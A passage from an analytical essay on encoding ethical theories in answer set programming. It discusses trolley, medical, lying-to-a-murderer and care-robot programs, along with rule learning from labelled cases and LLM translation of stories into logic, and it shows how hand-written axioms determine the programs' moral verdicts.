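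The mistake may exist only in the paper. Berreby and colleagues refer readers to an online repository for the complete code, and their table shows the verdict that the correct name would produce. The rules printed in 2015 also differ from the code that produced the results. Berreby and colleagues' appendix lists `permissible(switch,0)` in the answer set, but no printed rule derives it.

The misspelling is easy to miss because it removes a prohibition, and the program treats the lack of a prohibition as permission. If the rule for double effect had instead required `per(benefitsCosts,A)`, the same misspelling would have made all three treatments fail, and somebody would probably have noticed.

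### Which rule takes precedence

Ganascia takes Constant to say that one should apply the most specific and most appropriate principle in each situation. ASP doesn't do this automatically. Suppose a programmer writes a general principle and a more specific one as two defaults:

```
asked. murderer.
tell_truth  :- asked, not -tell_truth.
-tell_truth :- asked, murderer, not tell_truth.
```

The last rule is more specific than the one above it, because it has all of that rule's factual conditions and one more. But the program still has two answer sets, one with `tell_truth` and one with `-tell_truth`. In Ganascia's program for Constant, the specific principle takes precedence only because Ganascia wrote the exception into the general principle by hand.

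Automatically preferring more specific rules would not always be desirable. "Never lie to a murderer on a Sunday" is more specific than "lie to murderers", but it isn't a better rule.

Exceptions to exceptions require further work. If the murderer is already in handcuffs, the excuse for lying to him presumably lapses, so the programmer has to change the rule for that excuse:

```
excused(X) :- to_murderer(X), not hearer_restrained(X).
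```

Defeasible rules were supposed to make this kind of rewriting unnecessary. To avoid it, the programmer would have to include an open-ended `not` condition in every exception from the start.

A tidier solution is to name the rules and state which overrides which:

```
defeated(R) :- applies(Q), overrides(Q,R), not defeated(Q).
binding(R)  :- applies(R), not defeated(R).
```

Suppose the rule about handcuffs overrides the excuse for lying to murderers, and that excuse overrides the duty to tell the truth. If all three apply, the excuse is defeated and the duty binds again. Without the condition `not defeated(Q)`, the defeated excuse would still cancel the duty. If two rules override each other, the program has two answer sets, which at least makes the conflict visible.

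Explicit priorities put the programmer's ranking in one place, where a reader can dispute it. Neither these priorities nor the levels and weights of weak constraints justify the ranking.

### Requiring a reason for permission

Classical negation can prevent a program from treating ignorance as permission:

```
per(A)  :- act(A), -imp(A).
-imp(A) :- assessed(A), not imp(A).
```

An action is now permissible only if the programmer has marked it as assessed and the program finds nothing wrong with it. The second rule still uses negation as failure, but only for assessed actions. For any other action, the program derives neither permission nor prohibition. The programmer can still be wrong about what counts as a full assessment.

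The drawback of forbidding actions until they are shown to be acceptable is that an agent may have no permissible action. This does little harm at a level crossing, where the agent can wait until it is clear that no train is coming. But a doctor who waits until every treatment has been shown to be acceptable may let patients die, and Kant's householder has to answer the murderer straight away. Which default is safer therefore depends on what happens if the agent does nothing, so a general rule about permission can't settle it in advance.

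### Arguments with weights

Another approach is to let principles conflict and show the user the possible resolutions. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) treats ethical principles as assumptions, which an argument attacks by deriving their contraries. A stable extension is a set of assumptions that do not attack one another but attack every assumption outside the set.

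In their example, a care robot brings medication to a patient who refuses it. The principle of beneficence supports giving the medication, and the principle of autonomy supports withholding it. Each action attacks the other principle, so there are two stable extensions, one for each principle. The clingo implementation uses a pair of rules with crossed `not`s to include or exclude each assumption, so unlike the trolley program, it makes real use of several answer sets.

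Baldi and colleagues then add weights, but only to facts, because they want to avoid ranking principles in advance. The risk to the patient's health has a weight of 7 and the refusal a weight of 9. A conclusion takes the lowest weight among the conditions used to derive it, so giving the medication has a weight of 7 and not giving it has a weight of 9. The attacks between the two principles both have a weight of 7:

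- autonomy against beneficence: min(9, 7) = 7
- beneficence against autonomy: min(7, 9) = 7

The user can set an "inconsistency budget" and ignore attacks whose weight is within it. With a budget of at least 7, a third extension contains both principles, along with both giving and not giving the medication. Baldi and colleagues conclude that the program slightly recommends not giving it, because 9 is more than 7, and that a human operator can override this recommendation.

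The comparison still depends on a ranking of principles. A risk of 7 and a refusal of 9 measure different things, and whoever chose the two scales decided how much risk outweighs a given strength of refusal. The patient in the example also has reduced mental capacity, which many people would think weakens the authority of a refusal. The model uses this only to estimate risk and leaves the weight of the refusal unchanged.

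Some researchers doubt that argumentation suits such dilemmas. According to Dyoub and colleagues, Sergot found an argumentation model of the dilemma about diabetic people unsatisfactory and hard to scale, and replaced it with "defeasible conditional imperatives" in ASP.

Argumentation can also permit an action because information is missing. If the patient does not refuse, Baldi and colleagues get a single extension in which giving the medication satisfies both principles. In the program, this case corresponds to leaving out the fact that the patient refuses, so the result would be the same if the robot had never asked.

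## Where the commonsense axioms come from

Somebody has to enter the patient's refusal into the care robot's program as a fact. Every program described so far relies on hand-supplied axioms like this one. These are facts, rankings or causal laws that the programmer writes and the solver uses but does not derive.

In 2007, Ganascia distinguished two kinds of commonsense axioms. Those for his predicate `consequence` express physical causality. An agent therefore needs adequate knowledge of the world before it can reason about right and wrong, and he concludes that science contributes to ethics. Those for his predicate `worse` express values, which he says depend on the agent's culture, social environment or personal commitments. He does not justify any particular set of values and assumes that somebody has already specified one.

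### What the programmers typed in

The programs contain other kinds of axiom too. This table lists the main entries for the murderer at the door (2007), the trolley (2015), the medical trial (2017) and Pablo's lies (2025):

| Kind | 2007 | 2015 | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal facts | telling the truth leads to a murder | how the train moves; a crash kills people and stops the train | how many patients each treatment cures and kills; Gamma's dead supply organs | when the Falangists check a place, harm Pablo or kill Ramon |
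| Values and weights | lying and murder are each worse than anything not shown to be worse than them | which facts are rights; everyone counts equally | helpfulness or a right to life; all weights are 1 | a utility for each physical action; maxims against lying and enabling murder |
| Social assumptions | nobody trusts a liar; a society without trust is unacceptable | none | all three treatments follow one general rule | hostile people don't deserve the truth |
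| Actions | tell the truth or lie | turn the switch or push | three treatments | what Pablo can tell the Falangists |
| Aims and intentions | to answer the question | none entered | to cure | Pablo's motive is benevolent |

One can check most of the causal facts by observation, at least in principle. Hospital records, for example, would show how many patients Gamma killed. But observation can't establish that a cure and a death should have the same weight. The list of actions also reflects choices, even though it looks factual. The trolley program leaves out doing nothing and the medical program leaves out withholding treatment, and either omission can affect which action comes out as permissible.

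A single entry can also have both a causal and a moral role. In the slides by Icard and colleagues, the Falangists kill Ramon if they are hostile and find him in a place they consider credible. Their hostility is also why they don't deserve the truth. If the programmer deletes the entry for hostility, nobody kills Ramon, but Pablo also loses his excuse for lying. The 2026 version separates these roles, so it can include a friend who would kill Ramon but does not count as a murderer.

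### Removing one fact

Removing an axiom and running the program again can show how much a verdict depends on that axiom. The following results come from working through Ganascia's three programs by hand and are not his own. The hand calculations use the corrected rule for an ideal world and require the Kantian householder to answer.

| Fact removed | Least unjust act | Kantian test | Constant's principles |
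|---|---|---|---|
| none | truth or lie | truth | lie |
| telling the truth leads to a murder | truth | truth | truth |
| by default, murder is worse than other things | truth | truth | truth |
| nobody trusts a liar | truth or lie | truth or lie | lie |

Once the programmer removes the murder, the program for Constant has the householder tell the murderer the truth, as he tells the neighbour who asks the same question.

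The Kantian verdict does not change, because that test ignores consequences and depends on the trust axiom instead, as the last row shows.

A programmer would leave out the line about the murder if they knew the caller was harmless, or if they had failed to notice that the caller was dangerous. The program for Constant gives the same answer in both cases, so it protects the friend only if somebody has already worked out what the caller will do. The Kantian program doesn't depend on that prediction, but only because it gives the friend away whether or not the caller is dangerous.

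The trolley program depends just as heavily on one of its values, the fact that being alive is a right. Without it, no event is bad, so no rule forbids anything, and the program has two answer sets, one with the switch and one with the push.

### Entering intentions and entering causes

Berreby and colleagues wrote their trolley program partly in response to Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2007 program, which used ready-made labels for intentional killings. They wanted to "displace the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program itself".

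Besides objecting to the labels, they argue that this approach requires a different program for each new case, even when the cases have a lot in common. They also point out that the conditions in the rules do not settle which label is right. For example, the conditions that make the killing intentional in the push case would also be true if the man had slipped and fallen onto the track.

The 2015 program largely avoids this problem. It starts from facts about where the train goes and what a crash does, and derives that the push uses a death to save the five. The same ethical rules apply to the switch. The programmer no longer enters "intentional", but the rules assume that using a harm as a means is equivalent to intending it.

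The criticism applies more to the 2017 framework. In that paper, Berreby and colleagues object to Pereira and Saptawijaya's use of statements about specific actions to determine the ethical assessment. But their own rule for Kant's formula also needs such statements, which specify the doctor's aim in giving each treatment.

Even the causal entries can determine a moral verdict. In the medical program, Gamma directly cures 20 patients, and a separate line makes the 30 deaths produce 30 more cures. Double effect forbids Gamma because of that line. If the programmer deleted it and entered all 50 cures as direct effects of the treatment, the numbers of cured and dead would stay the same, but the deaths would no longer lead to anything good. Working through the rules by hand shows that double effect would then permit Gamma, with either helpfulness or the right to life as the good.

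That is still better than labelling the killings, because doctors could investigate whether the cures depended on organs from the dead, and two people with opposite views about Gamma could agree on the answer. To decide whether a killing was "intentional", they would first have to agree on what intention is. Berreby and colleagues have replaced part of the moral judgment with a description of events, so the verdict is reliable only if that description is accurate.

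### When a death is part of the action

Sarmiento and colleagues find the shortcut they warned against, writing the death into the action "pull the lever", in programs by Limarga and colleagues and by Bonnemains and colleagues. One can see its effect by adding a line to the 2015 trolley program:

```
effect(switch, neg(alive(group2))).
```

Here `group2` is the one person on the side track. The switch now ends a right directly, so it is a bad action in itself. The first condition of double effect forbids such actions however many people they save. Since the push is also impermissible, the program no longer has an answer set. (This too is a result worked out by hand.)

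The added line changes the moral question from whether one may send a danger towards fewer people to whether one may kill one person to save five, even though the same people live and die. Many people would answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

Ganascia's line about the murder uses the same shortcut, since it leaves out the murderer's decision. Kant would have objected, because he regarded the harm to the friend as an accident. Constant could perhaps accept it, because the premises Kant quotes from him refer only to a truth that harms others.

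### What toy stories leave out

Sarmiento and colleagues also explain why such shortcuts seemed to work. Most of the programs are about thought experiments, which philosophers design to help us understand why we judge very similar cases differently. These thought experiments therefore contain few relevant factors, few possible actions and no uncertainty about outcomes. The programmer has to formalize both a moral rule and a situation, and whoever wrote the thought experiment has already removed much of the detail that would make the situation hard to formalize.

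Toy stories are still useful for testing rules. They can show whether a set of rules yields a verdict in a given case, and they make it easy to find the line responsible. Running a small case by hand also exposes mistakes, such as the misspelled prohibition in the 2017 rules. Ganascia suggests using such programs to teach students about different ethical systems, since a program can derive all the behaviour that each system recommends.

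They can't show that an agent would recognize the case if it came up. In the 2007 program, the householder already knows that telling the truth will lead to a murder. A person answering a real door hears only a question, and the murderer may hide his purpose, as he does in Korsgaard's version.

Real cases also have no author to select the relevant details. Sarmiento and colleagues mention further details that could affect which actions are permissible in the story of the two factories that pollute a lake. The speaker factory might employ many of the villagers while the medicine factory has automated its production, or the authorities might have permitted only one factory's discharges.

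The programmer could add either of these, along with countless irrelevant details. Choosing among them already takes moral judgment, and no rule in the program helps with it.

Ganascia's paper gives an example of software that has a reasonable rule but misses relevant facts about the situation. At a symposium in 2006, researchers described personal assistants called "elves", which kept people's diaries and arranged their travel. One elf rang its user at 3 a.m. to tell him that his 10 o'clock plane would be late. Another failed to detect that its user, who was in his office finishing an important project, was unavailable. Telling people about delays is a good rule with an obvious exception for people who are asleep, but a program can apply the exception only if it can establish that the person is asleep.

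### Learning a rule from labelled answers

One can try to learn moral rules from cases instead of writing them by hand. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi do this for customer service in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*. Company codes require honesty and confidentiality but don't specify what these require when a customer asks about a product. Dyoub and colleagues wanted to generate more detailed rules that managers could use to evaluate employees' answers and that could later guide chatbots.

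Their method is inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that explain a set of examples. It starts with background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. The learner looks for a set of rules H such that B and H together imply the positive examples but not the negative ones:

B ∪ H ⊨ E⁺ and B ∪ H ⊭ E⁻

The user also supplies mode declarations, which list the predicates that may occur in the head or the body of a learned rule. Without them, there would be far too many rules to search.

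In the main example, a customer asks about a product, and the employee replies that it is environmentally friendly. The trainer labels this answer unethical because it uses a sensitive slogan that is irrelevant to the question. The learner also receives two more unethical answers, `xxx` and `yyy`, with the same two features, and two acceptable ones, `zzz` and `eee`, with neither. A system called XHAIL then works in three steps:

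1. **Abduction.** It finds the statements that would account for the labels, which here are that the slogan, `xxx` and `yyy` are unethical.
2. **Deduction.** For each of these statements, it builds a rule whose conditions are all the permitted facts that hold of that answer. It then replaces the names with variables, which makes the three rules identical.
3. **Induction.** It deletes as many rules and conditions as it can while still classifying every example correctly.

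The learned rule is:

```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).
```

XHAIL took 1.7 seconds on a laptop to learn it. The test consists of five answers, four of which are empty placeholders.

The examples don't fully support this rule, though it sounds sensible. In the set of five, the sensitive answers are also the irrelevant ones, so a rule that calls all sensitive answers unethical would classify every answer correctly, as would one that calls all irrelevant answers unethical. Since the third step prefers fewer conditions, XHAIL should return one of these shorter rules. To show that both conditions matter, the trainer would need further cases, such as a customer who asks whether the product is good for the environment and gets an honest yes.

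### More cases and more labels

In a second run, Dyoub and colleagues gave the system three cases, from which it learned three rules in 9.4 seconds. One was the slogan. In another, an employee gives a client's information to a second client without checking that the second is authorized to have it. The printed rule for this case seems to contain a mistake:

```
unethical(tell(V2,infoabout(V2))) :-
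    not authorized(tell(V1,infoabout(V2))), client(V1), client(V2).
```

Read literally, it forbids telling clients about their own affairs whenever some other client isn't authorized to hear about them. The first `V2` should presumably be `V1`.

In the remaining case, an employee tells a customer that a competitor uses substandard materials. The trainer labels this unethical even if the claim is true, because it is unprofessional to speak badly of competitors. That judgment is debatable, especially if the materials were dangerous. But the learner must accept every label, and it generalizes this one into a rule against giving customers negative information about competitors.

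XHAIL has to learn everything again from the full set of examples whenever a new case arrives, and it becomes very slow as the set grows. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, therefore switched to ILED, a system that revises its existing rules one case at a time. Their demonstration has six cases. The first four are the most instructive:

| Case | Trainer's label | An answer is now unethical if |
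|---|---|---|
| It calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | unethical | it is an answer |
| It makes a claim supported by evidence | acceptable | no evidence supports it |
| It warns that customers will get fat without the product, which exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | unethical | no evidence supports it |
| It exploits emotions without spreading a false belief | acceptable | no evidence supports it or it spreads a false belief |

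After one case, the system learns a rule that labels every possible answer unethical, because that is the shortest rule that fits. The second case corrects this. The published table lists no change after the third case, but the existing rule doesn't seem to cover that case's answer, because the program has no fact about evidence for it. The rule about false beliefs appears after the fourth case.

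The fourth label also conflicts with what Dyoub and colleagues set out to teach. They write that it is unethical to evoke emotions like fear or sadness to manipulate customers. But the trainer accepts an answer that exploits emotions, so the learner, which follows the labels, cannot learn a rule that fits them all and forbids the practice in itself.

In both papers, people also decide which features an answer has. Dyoub and colleagues repeat the objection that Pereira and Saptawijaya specified the link between actions and consequences by hand. But their own trainers enter by hand that a slogan is irrelevant or that an answer spreads a false belief, which is most of what judging a sales pitch involves.

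Other systems have used inductive logic programming to learn rankings. Dyoub and colleagues describe one called MedEthEx, by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen. It learns when a health professional should accept a patient's refusal of a recommended treatment and when to try to change the patient's mind. Each training case includes the preferred action and scores from −2 to 2 for how far each action satisfies or violates each duty. The duties don't need to be ranked in advance, but someone still has to provide the scores, and Dyoub and colleagues doubt that ethical duties can be quantified this way.

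### Translating stories with a language model

A language model can take over some of the typing. LLM2LAS, which Borroto and colleagues presented in 2025, combines the open model Llama 3.3 70B with the solver clingo and with ILASP, a system that learns answer set programs. It answers questions about short stories as follows:

1. A language tool replaces pronouns with names.
2. The language model translates each sentence into an atom, with a few worked examples in the prompt as a guide. "Mary went to the garden" becomes `go_to(mary,garden)`.
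3. The system turns the atoms into event calculus statements. A sentence with the verb "to be" starts a fluent, or ends one if it is negated, and any other sentence becomes an event.
4. Clingo tries to answer the question.
5. If the answer is wrong, ILASP uses the story, the question, and correct and incorrect answers to learn the missing rules.

The language model also drafts the mode declarations, which Dyoub and colleagues supplied themselves.

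In one example, Daniel goes to the kitchen and then to the bedroom, and the question is where he is. The system has the rule that facts persist but doesn't yet have any connection between going somewhere and being there. These two rules, written by hand to fit the example, would supply it:

```
initiatedAt(be(P,L),T)  :- happensAt(go_to(P,L),T).
terminatedAt(be(P,L),T) :- happensAt(go_to(P,M),T), holdsAt(be(P,L),T).
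```

Two examples of commonsense axioms are that a person who goes to a place is then at that place, and that a person who goes somewhere else is no longer at the old place. The Paris group wrote axioms of this kind by hand for the train example.

Borroto and colleagues tested LLM2LAS on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks from Facebook Research, with 1,000 training examples for each task:

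| Tasks | Help from people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tasks, including simple deduction, negation and finding a path | none | 100% |
| Counting what somebody is carrying | a rule for counting | 100% |
| Relative positions of objects | a reformulated task that avoids recursive rules | 97.8% |
| Combining two or three facts; relations such as "who gave what to whom" | none that worked | unsolved |

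Yang and colleagues' earlier system, which used GPT-3 to translate the stories but relied on rules handwritten by experts, scored 100% on all 17 tasks that LLM2LAS solved. The learned rules therefore performed almost as well as the handwritten ones on these tasks. On the unsolved tasks, there were too many possible rules for ILASP to search.

### Why moral stories would be harder

None of the bAbI tasks is a moral case. In the closest one, which is about motives, Jason is thirsty and goes to the kitchen, and the system has to answer why he went there. The system solved this task, but Jason's thirst is given in the story. To judge Pablo, a system would have to distinguish a lie that protects Ramon from one meant to get him killed, and the two lies could use the same words.

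Borroto and colleagues say that their approach struggles with notions left unstated in a story, such as that someone who receives a gift then owns it. Stories about ethics leave out many such notions. Readers of the story of the murderer don't need to be told that he will go where he thinks the friend is, that an attack can kill, or that dead people stay dead. A translator that records only what the text states would miss the causal fact on which Constant's verdict depends.

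Kant's version has a further difficulty because LLM2LAS assigns each sentence a time according to its position in the story. If the narrator mentions only at the end that the friend had already slipped out, the system would place his departure after the householder's answer. That would make the lie false when the householder told it, and Kant's example depends on its being true.

Borroto and colleagues suggest using a language model to supply the world knowledge that stories leave out, but they have not built this yet. The model would then be a source of axioms as well as a translator, so somebody would need to check the axioms it added.

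These systems take over some kinds of axiom better than others:

| Kind of axiom | What a system can supply | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | a translation of what the text states | facts that the text leaves out |
| Causal laws | simple laws learned from stories with known answers | the persistence of facts, and any law that is too costly to learn |
| Moral rules | general rules learned from labelled cases | the labels and, so far, the morally relevant features |
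| Rankings of duties | preferences learned from scored cases | the scores and the preferred actions |
| List of actions | none in these tests | all of it |
| Aims | motives that the text states | aims that the text leaves out |

The labels are the biggest difference between stories about Daniel and stories about ethics. Everybody agrees that Daniel is in the bedroom. Suppose instead that Kant and Constant each train a learner on three answers: telling a neighbour the truth, lying to a neighbour and lying to a murderer. They agree that the first is acceptable and the second is wrong, but they label the third differently. If the learner can use the predicates `lie` and `to_murderer`, the shortest rules that fit each set of labels are:

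```
unethical(X) :- lie(X).
unethical(X) :- lie(X), not to_murderer(X).
```

Kant's labels produce the first rule, and Constant's produce the second. This example is not from any of the papers. Neither learner could discover that the dispute is about who has a right to the truth, because neither has a predicate for that right. If Constant added one, he would also have to specify which hearers in the training set had that right.
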